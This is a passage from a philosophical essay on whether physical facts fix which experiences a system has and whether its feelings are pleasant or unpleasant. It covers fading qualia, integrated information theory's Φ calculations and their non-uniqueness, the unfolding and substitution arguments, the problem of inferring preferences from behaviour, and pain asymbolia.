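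Chalmers also imagines installing B's silicon circuit in A's head as a spare, with a switch that determines which circuit is in control. If the two circuits produce different experiences, each flip of the switch changes A's experience. Somebody could flip it many times while A stares at a tomato, and the colour he sees would change back and forth. But because the circuits do exactly the same job, the rest of his brain would carry on as if nothing had happened. He wouldn't gasp, hesitate or think that something looked different. Chalmers considers this even less credible than Joe's predicament, and concludes that the two circuits must produce the same experience.

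If both arguments are sound, what a system is made of doesn't matter in our world, and a bridge based on fine-grained organisation is correct for everybody. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if every conscious system has neurons, since the laws of nature might not allow any other material to have the required organisation.

The arguments also don't apply to Commander Data. He matches us only in respects familiar from common sense, so we couldn't turn one of us into him through a series of replacements that preserves fine-grained organisation. The arguments apply much better to Papineau's doppelganger, if S is detailed enough. But Papineau can answer them, because Chalmers's choice between sudden and gradual loss assumes that the robot at the end definitely feels nothing. If there is no fact about whether the robot feels anything,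 the word "conscious" clearly applies at the start of the series and gradually stops clearly applying, without anything being lost.

### Whether the subject could just be wrong

A defender of physical bridges can accept the whole story and say that Joe is mistaken and that the man with the switch in his head is too. Noticing a change means forming new beliefs and memories, and the surgeons chose chips that would leave his beliefs and memories as they were. We should therefore expect him not to notice a change, whether or not his experience changed.

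Chalmers replies that in every case we know of, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention judge their experiences more or less correctly, and nothing in Joe is malfunctioning. To say that he is systematically wrong is to separate experience from thought. That is a real drawback, but those cases all involve people with ordinary neurons, and whether people with chips would be as reliable is part of the dispute. Someone who already distrusts what a silicon robot says about its feelings has little reason to trust what a half-silicon man says about his.

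The two thought experiments also differ in how much error we have to accept. Joe has to be wrong about how vivid and detailed his experience is, while the man with the switch has to miss a change from one strong colour to another while he is looking for it. People do overlook large changes in a scene, but usually because they are attending to something else. If the second error is harder to accept, the defender of physical bridges could try to resist only the fading argument, but experiences that differ without disappearing would still be a problem.

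Mogensen resists the fading argument differently, by assuming that conscious neural activity has a holistic structure. If experience depends on a feature of the activity as a whole, we may be wrong to expect it to diminish a little with each neuron replaced. Mogensen considers the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

### The experiment that both sides would welcome

The operation from the 2025 discussion of Solomonoff induction, in which surgeons change a brain's electromagnetic field but not its computations, is an experiment of this kind. The writer cube_flipper predicted that the experience would change, and *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* predicted that it would not. Both writers would like to see the operation done, although it is far beyond present technology.

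It looks like a fair test, but both theories predict the same result.

| What the patient says afterwards | If experience depends on the field | If experience depends on computation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing has changed" | The experience changed and the patient can't tell | The experience stayed the same |
| "Everything looks different" | The surgeons failed to preserve the computations | The surgeons failed to preserve the computations |

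The patient's speech is the output of computations that the surgeons have left unchanged. If the surgery succeeds, the patient is certain to report no change whichever theory is true, so the report is not evidence for one theory over the other.

The post's author still thinks the test is important because a theory of consciousness should fit most of what people report. One commenter objected to calling the patient deluded, since you could equally say that moving to a different place deludes you about your experience. A defender of physical bridges can reply that the theory ties experience to the field, which the surgeons changed and which walking somewhere doesn't change. That gives the defender a principled reason to distrust the patient, but the reason comes from the theory being tested. Another commenter argued that biological and computational theories make identical empirical predictions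 in general, so only non-empirical reasoning can decide between them, and cited Chalmers as having provided it.

First-person access can't settle the question either, although it let Cai reject five of the six bridges. Suppose cube_flipper has the operation. It preserves every computation involved in looking at a tomato, remembering how tomatoes used to look, comparing the two and drawing a conclusion. Afterwards, cube_flipper will sincerely say that nothing has changed, even if something has. cube_flipper could notice a change only by thinking something new, which would mean the surgeons had changed a computation as well as a field.

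## Whether integrated information theory fixes one experience for each system

If experience depends on something other than the computations behind a person's reports, we can't learn what it is from those reports. Anyone who holds this view needs a theory that says what experience depends on, precisely enough to apply to brains, robots and logic gates alike. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators have developed through four versions, is one of the most detailed attempts. It uses the same procedure for every system, which starts with a description of how the system's parts affect one another and calculates a structure from it. According to the theory, this structure has exactly the form of the system's experience. If that is true and the calculation always gives one result, each system's experience has a single correct mapping to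 the physical world.

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) present the version of the theory that a 2026 review, *Integrated information theory*, still describes as current. They start from five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and translate each into a requirement on the physical system underlying the experience.

| Property | What IIT claims about every experience | What the system must do |
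|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | Affect itself |
| Information | It is specific | Pick out one cause state and one effect state |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Do this in a way that any cut would weaken |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders | Be more integrated than any system it overlaps with |
| Composition | It has parts that relate to each other | Have parts with causes and effects that overlap |

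### The procedure on two units

Suppose units A and B can each be on (1) or off (0), and at every step each copies the other's previous state. A is now on and B is off, so the current state is 10 and the next will be 01.

The effect repertoire lists the probability of each possible next state, given the current one. Here 01 has probability 1 and the other three states have probability 0. For a baseline, the procedure sets the system to each of its four possible states in turn and averages the results, which gives every next state a probability of 1/4. The score of a next state is

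*p* × log₂(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is its probability given the current state and *q* is its baseline probability. For 01 the score is 1 × log₂(4) = 2. The logarithm measures how much the current state raises the probability of the next one, and the factor *p* lowers the score if the system could also end up elsewhere.

The cause repertoire lists the probability of each possible previous state, treating all four as equally likely beforehand. Only 01 leads to 10, so the previous state must have been 01. State 10 is four times as likely after 01 as it is at baseline, so 01 again scores 2. The procedure selects the highest-scoring cause state and the highest-scoring effect state, and here both are 01.

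The procedure next searches for the system's weakest link. It cuts a connection by replacing the signal with a coin flip. If we cut the connection from A to B, B comes on only half the time, so the probability of 01 falls from 1 to 1/2 and the loss is 1 × log₂(2) = 1. The loss on the cause side is also 1. If the two differed, the smaller would count. Cutting the connection from B to A also gives a loss of 1, and cutting both gives a loss of 2.

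The minimum partition is the cut whose loss is smallest relative to the largest loss that a cut of that kind could cause in any system. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) prove in *System Integrated Information* that this largest loss equals the number of possible connections the cut severs. All three cuts therefore have a ratio of 1 (1/1, 1/1 and 2/2). When cuts tie, the rule is to take the one with the largest loss, so the system's integrated information, φₛ, is 2.

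The procedure then compares the system with others that share units with it. A alone has no effect on itself, because with B held off, A will be off next whatever its current state. The same is true of B. The pair therefore has the highest φₛ, which makes it a complex, IIT's name for a system that has an experience. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues with three noisy units, φₛ is 0.06 for one unit alone, 0.17 for a pair containing it and 0.13 for all three. The pair is the complex, and the trio has no experience even though it is integrated.

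The last step looks at what each part of the complex picks out.

| Part | Its cause | Its effect | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which is on | B was on | B will be on | 1 |
| B, which is off | A was off | A will be off | 1 |
| A and B together | Nothing beyond the rows above | Nothing beyond the rows above | 0 |

In IIT, the first two rows count as distinctions and the third is left out. Causes and effects that concern the same unit in the same state form relations. A's cause and effect both concern B being on, so they form a relation with a value of 1. B's cause and effect both concern A being off, so they form another relation with a value of 1. The two distinctions have no unit in common, so no relation connects them. Φ is the sum of the values of the two distinctions and two relations, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The form of this structure is supposed to be what the experience is like, and Φ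 is supposed to be how much experience there is.

Larger systems can have far richer structures. Albantakis and colleagues give two examples with six units each. In a ring where each unit copies the one before it, Φ is 7.65. In a more varied network, 24 distinctions form more than 600,000 relations, and Φ is 6,747.

### What the procedure settles

IIT avoids some of the earlier difficulties. Exchanging the names "on" and "off" changes none of these numbers, so it doesn't matter whether a gate is described as AND or OR. IIT also has a rule for grouping three voltages into two, which computationalists lacked. The correct grouping, unit size and time step are the ones that give the system the highest φₛ.

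The theory also separates experience from function. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that count eight coins before opening a gate. All three go through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their units are wired differently. Φ is 21.01 in the first and 3.64 in the second. The third splits into two small complexes because one of its units affects the other two but is not affected by them. Under IIT, the circuits have different experiences, although a mapping based on what they do would treat them alike.

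IIT's mapping from physical systems to experiences depends on structuralism about experience, so anyone who thinks that red has a nature beyond its relations will reject the mapping, whatever structure the calculation gives. The calculation also has to give only one structure for each system, which earlier versions of IIT failed to do.

### Eighty-three answers for two gates

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, examined version 3.0 of the theory. Its calculation includes finding, for each part of a system, the set of units that best serves as the part's cause and the set that best serves as its effect. Several sets can tie for the highest score, and each has a different probability distribution. The rest of the calculation uses that distribution, so the choice among tied sets affects Φ.

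Their example has an AND gate A and an OR gate B, and each gate receives the previous states of both. Both are now off. A is off whenever the previous state was 00, 01 or 10. The cause of A being off could be the previous state of A, of B or of both together, and all three candidates score 1/6.

To show the consequence, Hanson and Walker take the AND gate's contribution alone and compare it with a structure in which nothing constrains anything. The comparison measures how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how far. If the cause and the effect each consist of both units, the distances are 1/3 and 1/2, so

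Φ = (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36.

If the cause and the effect each consist of A alone, the distances are half as large and Φ is 5/72. Hanson and Walker wrote a program that follows up every tie in the full calculation, and it found 83 values of Φ for these two gates. One of them is zero, so the theory implied both that the gates had an experience and that they had none. PyPhi, the standard software for calculating Φ, returned only one value, 0.0903, which hid the problem.

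They then checked ten systems, most of them from published studies. Only one, the pair of copying units described above, had a unique value. A model of the fission yeast cell cycle had 244 values between 0 and 0.83, of which the original study had published 0.09. Three of the ten systems had both zero and positive values.

Krohn and Ostwald had already discussed such ties in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016). One of their solutions was to define Φ by the winning scores alone, regardless of which distributions achieved them. This gives Φ one value but loses the shape that was supposed to explain what the experience is like. The creators of version 3.0 had proposed taking the largest of the tied sets, and Krohn and Ostwald also proposed taking the smallest, but tied sets are often the same size. A fourth proposal, by a researcher named Moon, is to reject all the tied sets because removing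 any one of them leaves the highest score unchanged. This gives zero for the AND and OR gates, which Hanson and Walker consider clearly integrated.

Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, which would make the problem worse for brains. This argument is weak because it assumes there are at most *n*² ways to spread *n* equal units of probability over *n* states. For four units and four states there are 35 ways, which exceeds the assumed limit of 16. Whether large systems have many ties remains an open question.

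### How version 4.0 breaks ties

The 4.0 procedure measures information differently and has rules for ties. Most of these rules apply what Albantakis and colleagues call the principle of maximal existence: "what exists is what exists the most." If two cause states have the same score, the procedure takes the one that gives the higher φₛ, and if they still tie, the one that gives the higher Φ. Some ties don't need to be broken. Marshall and colleagues describe a ring of four units that can be divided equally easily in two ways, but φₛ is 0.3393 for both, and the procedure needs only that value. If two overlapping systems tie for the highest φₛ, neither is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues expect any remaining ties to be harmless, because the structures would in general be identical from the system's own perspective, differing only in how they are labelled.

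For the AND and OR gates, the new procedure gives one answer. While the AND gate is off, it stays off whatever the OR gate sends it. Replacing that signal with a coin flip therefore makes no difference, so φₛ is zero and the pair is not a complex. Hanson and Walker would probably object that the gates are wired together, but a defender can reply that the wire from the OR gate to the AND gate makes no difference in this state.

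Uniqueness now depends on the tie-breaking rules, which are hard to derive from the nature of experience. In the pair of copying units, φₛ was 2 because the rule favoured the largest loss. But IIT also has a principle of minimal existence, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", which is why the procedure looks for the weakest link. If this principle also decided ties between cuts, φₛ would be 1. Both principles sound reasonable, and introspection doesn't show which one should apply.

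The formulas have changed too, with versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 of the theory each measuring the difference between probability distributions in a different way. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019), Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued that if Φ is identical to the amount of consciousness, the theory's axioms must allow only one formula. They found three ways in which the version current at the time was not well defined. Albantakis and colleagues defend version 4.0's measure with a proof that no other measure has all three properties they want. This is an improvement, but the proof can't show that experience requires those properties.

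Even IIT 4.0 changed between its preprint and its publication. The preprint held everything outside the system fixed in its present state. The 2023 journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* does this only for effects. For causes, it calculates the probabilities of the surroundings' possible earlier states. The two versions can therefore give different answers for a system that interacts with its environment, although each gives one unambiguous answer. We need evidence to choose between them, or between IIT and a different theory.

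### A network without loops

Suppose a lamp has to come on when somebody presses a button and stay on afterwards. A single OR gate can control it if its inputs are the button's signal and its own previous output. Three OR gates in a row can do the same job for three seconds without a loop. Each gate controls the lamp for one second, using the button's signal during that second and the output of the gate before it.

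Engineers call the first circuit recurrent and the second feedforward. The feedforward chain as a whole has a φₛ of zero because its last gate sends nothing back to the others. Adding more gates in this way lets us unfold any recurrent network with discrete states into a feedforward one that behaves identically for as long as we like.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues based an argument on this. *When philosophical nuance matters*, a paper critical of it, describes its targets as causal-structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the brain. They include IIT and recurrent processing theory. The unfolding argument goes roughly as follows:

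1. Scientists learn about other people's experiences from what they say and do.
2. For every recurrent network there is a feedforward one that does the same things.
3. A causal-structure theory gives the two networks different experiences, or gives one of them none.
4. So no experiment could support the theory's verdict, and the theory is either false or unscientific.

Supporters of IIT accept the second and third steps. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper that introduced version 3.0, already described feedforward "zombie" systems that do complicated things and experience nothing. Albantakis and colleagues say that consciousness is about being, not doing, so they think an ordinary digital computer would experience nothing, or almost nothing, even while running a program that behaved like a person.

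Others object to the comparison itself. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolding a network the size of the human brain, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might take more than astronomical resources. The unfolded copy also behaves like the original only as long as nobody interferes with it. If we break the third gate in the chain, the lamp fails only in the third second, while breaking the looped gate affects every second from then on. An engineer could use this to tell the circuits apart, as she could by looking at the wiring, but she still couldn't tell whether the difference in wiring affects experience.

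*Time consciousness* traces the dispute to the assumption that time comes in discrete steps. IIT can't easily resolve the dispute by rejecting this assumption, because its own calculation relies on it.

*When philosophical nuance matters* points out that IIT and recurrent processing theory could count as forms of functionalism, since they allow any material to have the right causal structure. Doerig and colleagues describe function in less detail. This resembles Papineau's problem of how much detail to include in the structural property S. The looped gate and the chain are the same if we describe only inputs and outputs, but they differ if we also describe what each gate does to the others. The unfolding argument therefore threatens Chalmers's principle of fine-grained organisation as much as IIT.

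### When reports and predictions come apart

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel turned the point about networks into a general argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). A test of any theory of consciousness compares two things. One is the experience that scientists infer from a system's reports or behaviour, and the other is the experience that the theory predicts from data about its workings. A substitution replaces a system *p* with another, *S*(*p*), such that

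report of *S*(*p*) = report of *p*, but prediction for *S*(*p*) ≠ prediction for *p*,

where the two predictions are incompatible. Scientists will infer the same experience in both cases, since the reports are the same. That experience can't match both predictions, so the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems. For example, if Ben and an unfolded copy of Ben both say "red", scientists infer an experience of red in both, and IIT is wrong about the copy. If reports and predictions can vary independently, a substitution is always available, and the theory is false before anyone has run an experiment.

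The obvious remedy, tying the predictions to the reports, makes the theory impossible to falsify. For example, if seeing red just is being disposed to say "red", as one theory might have it, then the prediction changes whenever the report changes, so the two always agree, whatever anyone experiences.

Some researchers had hoped that the unfolding argument and others like it would affect only causal-structure theories such as IIT, but the substitution argument also targets functionalist theories. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replied that no substitutions exist for a broad class of theories he calls Level-1 functionalist. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), Hoel argues that functionalist and computational theories are vulnerable too. If a theory's prediction depends on which program a system runs, one can substitute another program that computes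 the same function, as merge sort can replace insertion sort. To avoid this, a theory has to ignore how the function is computed, which brings it close to the theory about saying "red".

The substitution argument assumes that scientists should take a report at face value whatever produced it, and IIT's supporters have good reason to reject that assumption. We trust what Ben says about his experience because he is built like us, and that reason doesn't extend to a copy built to give the same answers by a different route. Albantakis and colleagues propose to test IIT on human brains and then, if it does well, to use it to draw conclusions about animals and machines. So the substitution argument doesn't refute IIT. It does mean that nothing a feedforward machine says or does could count for or against IIT's claim that the machine feels nothing, which leaves the claim underdetermined, as in the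 case of Commander Data.

### What experiments on people have tested

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. Hanson and Walker estimate that version 3.0 of the theory requires about 13ᵐ elementary calculations for a system of *m* units, or around 2 × 10²² for 20 units. Researchers therefore test predictions that don't require the exact number. The best known is that Φ should be high when people are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Albantakis and colleagues report that a crude approximation of Φ has distinguished conscious people from unconscious ones. Other theories that link consciousness to complex brain activity would predict this too. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, a 2024 review, criticises IIT because no prediction specific to it had come true.

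In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test in *Nature* of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. The team recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at pictures for different lengths of time. As IIT's supporters had predicted, areas towards the back of the brain carried information about the pictures, and some stayed active for as long as a picture was there. But the team did not find the sustained synchrony between those areas that IIT's supporters had also predicted. Workspace theory's supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, which was mostly missing. The results are mixed evidence about where consciousness arises in the human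 brain. They provide very little evidence about whether an experience is identical to a causal structure, because other theories could also place consciousness at the back of the brain.

In IIT, a silent neuron still contributes to the structure, but only if it is able to fire. In one five-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, Φ is above 10.79 while a particular unit is off, and permanently disabling that unit in its off state reduces Φ to 3.31. If the same holds in a brain, disabling silent neurons should change a person's experience even if the activity of every neuron remains the same, a prediction that supporters of rival theories would find strange.

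But the person would report no change because, as with the patient whose surgeons altered only the brain's electromagnetic field, the activity that produces words and memories is the same as before. This substitution takes place within a single human brain, so IIT's supporters can't entirely escape the problem by testing the theory only on people. They can say that the change was too subtle to report, or that reports are unreliable in such cases, but then reports can't confirm the theory's most distinctive prediction. Experiments can still usefully show whether Φ rises and falls roughly with consciousness, but they can't show that the exact structure is the experience.

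### Experience relative to an observer

IIT treats experience as absolute, in that a complex exists for itself regardless of what anyone else observes. The physicist Nir Lahav and the philosopher Zachariah Neemeh reject this assumption in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* (2022). They compare consciousness to properties that an object has only relative to an observer. A cup on a train table is at rest relative to the passengers and moving relative to someone on the platform, and neither description is more correct. On their view, Ben's brain likewise has conscious experience relative to Ben's own frame of reference, but only patterns of neural activity relative to Ana's. They think this avoids treating consciousness either as an illusion or as something fundamental added to the physical world.

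The theory resembles the sceptic's suggestion that "Ben is conscious" could be true for Ben and not for Ana, but it makes the question of bridges easier to state. In physics, a rule connects the frames. If the train travels at 30 metres per second, then

speed relative to the platform = speed relative to the train + 30,

for everything that moves along the train in the direction of travel. (At speeds near that of light the rule is more complicated, but there is still only one.) A bridge would be the corresponding rule for minds, taking the neural patterns in Ana's frame to the experiences in Ben's.

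Relativity alone doesn't supply this rule. One candidate rule maps the signal in Ben's brain to red, another maps it to green, and under both the experience exists in Ben's frame but not in Ana's. Passengers and people on the platform can each measure the cup's speed and compare their numbers, which is how we know to add 30 rather than 40. Ben can't share his measurement this way, because his words fit both rules.

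Lahav and Neemeh do say something about what the first-person frame measures. As Kromer (2026), in *Evaluating the biological relevance of the relativistic theory of consciousness*, quotes them, it measures what neural patterns represent. The representation of an apple triggers memories, emotions and movements, and for the system this is what it means to be an apple. That does suggest one transformation for everybody, from the role of a pattern to an experience. But it is then functional role that does the work, and the theory takes over the problems of any role-based bridge, including colours that could trade places without changing their roles. (Kromer, who finds the theory thought-provoking, doubts its concept of consciousness and its relevance to biology, and sets the mathematics aside because he thinks it sheds no light on either.)

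Making experience relative also doesn't remove the question of which mapping from physical states to experiences is correct. "The cup is at rest relative to the train" is true for everyone, including people on the platform. Likewise, if Ben sees red in his own frame, then it is true for Ana too that Ben sees red in Ben's frame, and any mapping on which he sees green in that frame is wrong.

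## Whether another agent's feeling is pain or pleasure

A mistake about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, is more serious than a mistake about which colours Ben sees, which may do him no harm. Someone who takes Ben's agony for delight will try to give him more of it. We usually judge valence by what an agent seeks and avoids, inferring what it wants from what it does, and what it feels from what it wants.

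### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the first inference. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it, and a planner *p*, which turns the scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes as well as its good sense. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

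Suppose a small robot on a hot plate can stay or leave, and it always leaves. Two explanations fit.

| | Score for staying | Score for leaving | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | −0.8 | 0.2 | Choose the highest score | Leave |
| −*R* | 0.8 | −0.2 | Choose the lowest score | Leave |

One explanation is that the robot wants to get off the plate and does. Another is that it wants to stay and always does the opposite of what it wants. More observations won't show which is right. If the robot also goes to its charger whenever it can, that fits both explanations, because charging gets a high score under the first and a low one under the second.

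The same trick works for any agent, however irrational. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses all the scores it receives and then does what *p* would do. It follows that

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

Simplicity doesn't decide between the two explanations either. We can turn a program for one into a program for the other by reversing the signs in both parts, which takes only a few instructions in any ordinary programming language. Reversing them again restores the original, so neither program can be much longer than the other. Which is slightly shorter depends on the language, as it did for bridges. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could make any explanation the shortest.

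They also show that some of the shortest explanations are absurd. In one, the agent wants nothing, so every action scores zero, and the planner still produces the observed behaviour. They argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible account of a person is longer because it has to describe each bias precisely. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If sensible accounts are longer, a strict preference for short explanations would lead us to conclude that people have no preferences.

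Looking inside the agent can help, but only if we know what its internal states stand for. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, in which case she works out from the cards that she will probably win, and calls. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she infers from his confidence that she will probably lose, and calls for that reason. The two procedures differ when written out, but to tell which one Alice's brain is running, we need to know which of her brain states represents the chance of winning.

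For the robot, wanting something seems to be just tending to bring it about, so its two explanations would be the same explanation in different notation. Programmers already treat them this way. Some write programs that maximise a reward and others write programs that minimise a loss, and nobody thinks the second kind dislikes what it does. This account is too simple for people, who often fail to get what they want. Someone who keeps losing at chess doesn't necessarily want to lose. To allow for such failures, we need assumptions about how competent people are at pursuing their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and show that we cannot learn them from observation alone. Human beings seem to share many of them, which is why we often agree about what other people want.

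### From wanting to feeling

The theorem is about preferences and applies equally to agents that feel nothing. To infer whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant, we need a further premise, such as that an experience is unpleasant if and only if the agent wants it to stop for its own sake. If the robot has experiences and wants the heat to stop for its own sake, this premise implies that the heat is unpleasant to it. If the premise is false, the robot might find the heat pleasant and still want it to stop.

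The premise rules out swapping pain and pleasure only when combined with an account of wanting, such as the one that identifies wanting with a tendency to act. If we can't tell whether the robot's preferences are *R* or −*R*, we can't tell whether the heat is unpleasant either.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, the post about the Solomonoff argument, accepts half of the premise. It says desire is inherent to pain and suffering, because an experience counts as either only if something wants it not to happen. Physical bridges don't depend on desire, so one that assigned pain to a particular pattern in an electromagnetic field could imply that a being was in agony while it eagerly sought more of the same experience.

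Without the premise, it is hard to rule out that we have another agent's pleasure and pain the wrong way round. If the scale of valence is symmetrical, judgements of similarity can't reveal that somebody's scale is reversed, just as they can't reveal that somebody sees evenly spaced shades of grey in reverse. The obvious difference between the two ends is that agents pursue one and avoid the other, but this distinguishes pleasure from pain only if agents are motivated to pursue what feels good and avoid what feels bad.

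Commenters under the post disagreed about whether they do. One wrote that people who meditate a lot often lose their sense of agency and a layer of suffering with it, while "the baseline experience remains". They added that a toothache just feels bad, like a dissonance, and that pinching yourself hurts even though you want to do it. The reply was that pain changes so much once the aversion is gone that someone who met the two experiences separately wouldn't know they were related.

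The pinch is a weak counterexample, because we can want a pain for some purpose and still want the feeling itself to stop, as we do at the dentist's. The meditation reports are more interesting, but they don't describe unpleasantness without aversion. If the feeling that remains without aversion isn't unpleasant, it fits the premise, and we only have to decide whether to still call it pain.

### Patients who say it hurts and do not mind

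Pain asymbolia is a rare condition, caused by brain damage, in which people appear to feel pain without being bothered by it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first in 1928. One of their patients laughed when an examiner applied a painful stimulus, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held the hand out further.

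*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the clinical evidence. The strictest study, by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues in 1988, accepted only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no deficit in pain perception, and reacted inadequately to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Six people qualified. The researchers pricked and pinched them, squeezed their tendons, and applied painful heat and cold. The patients didn't complain, and some laughed. Three also received electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, they first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamperes, not significantly different from the 3.9 for five control subjects. But the range between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was over 600% greater for the patients.

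Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, adds that the patients' hearts sped up and they sweated, as other people do in pain. They were also indifferent to threats. They generally ignored needles, knives and hammers that investigators thrust at them, and one of Stengel's patients recognised a lorry's horn but didn't react, and was almost run over.

Philosophers have proposed several explanations. Nikola Grahek, whose 2007 book made the condition well known among them, thought ordinary pain has separable components. On his view, these patients have lost the component that makes pain unpleasant and moves us to act. Bain objects that this doesn't explain why they also ignore signs of danger, such as a warning or a knife.

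The philosopher Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. In his view, a pain is a command from the body, such as an order to keep weight off an ankle. The patients still receive the command but respond like someone who hears a policeman shout "stop" and doesn't realise it is meant for them. Bain takes Klein to mean that the pain is as unpleasant as ever. Bain's own view combines the two explanations. He thinks an unpleasant pain represents damage to the body as bad, and that people who can't care about their bodies no longer represent the damage that way, so their pain stops being unpleasant.

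*Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) suggests that the patients' brains fail to attribute the signals of damage to the self. People with depersonalisation, who feel detached from their own experiences, sometimes describe something similar. One said that a pain felt like somebody else's.

| Explanation | Is it pain? | Is it unpleasant? | Does it threaten the premise? |
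|---|---|---|---|
| Grahek: a component is missing | Yes | No | No |
| Klein, as Bain understands him: the patient no longer cares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bain: not caring removes the unpleasantness | Yes | No | No |
| Gerrans: the pain doesn't seem to be one's own | Yes | No | No |
| Griffith and Kind: the evidence doesn't show pain | Probably not | No | No |

Only the second explanation involves an unpleasant feeling that the patient doesn't want to end. It conflicts with the accounts of Berthier's patients, who reported nothing unpleasant. The other explanations that accept the pain as real cast doubt only on the stronger claim that all pain is unpleasant.

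Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolia patients are in pain at all. In the 1928 study, the examiner asked one patient the leading question "Did that hurt?" She said it did, but she didn't know what it really was and thought perhaps it was her heart. Many patients also had trouble understanding language. In a later group of ten, five recovered from asymbolia and their language problems in parallel, and two said they remembered the examiner inflicting the pain but hadn't felt it. In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood.

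These are good reasons not to rest a theory of pain on asymbolia, but some of the patients may still have felt pain. Bain notes that researchers have sometimes used "asymbolia" for people who were insensitive to pain, so the denials may come from people with a different condition. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, trace a related dispute, about whether asymbolia is one specific deficit or part of a broader syndrome, to a split between German and French medicine.

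None of the explanations in the table involves a swapped sign, in which the patient would seek out a feeling that was still unpleasant. The closest is Griffith and Kind's speculation that the body's command might have changed from protecting a body part to exposing it to harm, which could explain why some patients ask for more. But nothing suggests that these patients suffer while they laugh.

### Whether brain damage or reflexes can show the sign

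Brain damage might show which physical state makes an experience unpleasant. Berthier's patients all had damage in or near the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. Brain scans link the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala to the emotional side of pain. A physical bridge could therefore assign unpleasantness to activity in these regions.

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports tests on a man called Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and his entire amygdala to a viral infection. He put a hand in water at 0 °C four times and took it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In three of the trials, his pain ratings reached the top of the scale. The proposed bridge is therefore wrong about Roger, unless we disbelieve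 both his words and his behaviour. Feinstein and colleagues add that no study has replicated the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia.

Behaviour can also mislead us. Gerrans describes patients whose chronic pain was treated with lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. They said the pain was just as intense but no longer troubled them, yet they still recoiled from painful stimuli, sometimes more strongly than before the operation. Gerrans concludes that distress and aversive behaviour have no necessary connection. This doesn't refute the premise, which is about wanting, because a person can pull a hand away by reflex. But it makes the robot's leaving the hot plate weak evidence that it wants to leave, let alone that it suffers.

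In people, unpleasantness and the wish for it to stop seem to go together closely. If they are the same thing, no being could have pleasure and pain swapped, so that it wanted pleasant feelings to stop and unpleasant ones to continue. But they might go together only because of how human brains work, and we can't learn which is true from research on humans. If Papineau is right that our concept of pain was never precise enough to cover beings made of other materials, there may be no answer to whether some of those beings feel pain or pleasure.

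### Weighing every interpretation

Caspar Oesterheld doubts that there are objective facts about which algorithms a physical system carries out, and he has proposed a way to take a system's interests into account without settling on one interpretation of it. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from preference utilitarianism, the moral view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. It applies this view to a cellular automaton, where the physical description doesn't specify which groups of cells are agents or what they want.

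For every structure in the automaton, he considers every possible utility function *u*, which scores whole histories of the world. Each function gets a weight by Bayes' theorem:

*P*(*u* | structure) = *P*(structure | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(structure).

*P*(*u*) is how plausible the function is in itself, which could depend on its simplicity. *P*(structure | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick this structure. If a great many other structures would serve *u* equally well, this probability is low. That is why we don't credit a stone with wanting entropy to increase, even though entropy increases around it. The structure's welfare is then

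*U* = Σ *P*(*u* | structure) × *u*(history), summed over all *u*.

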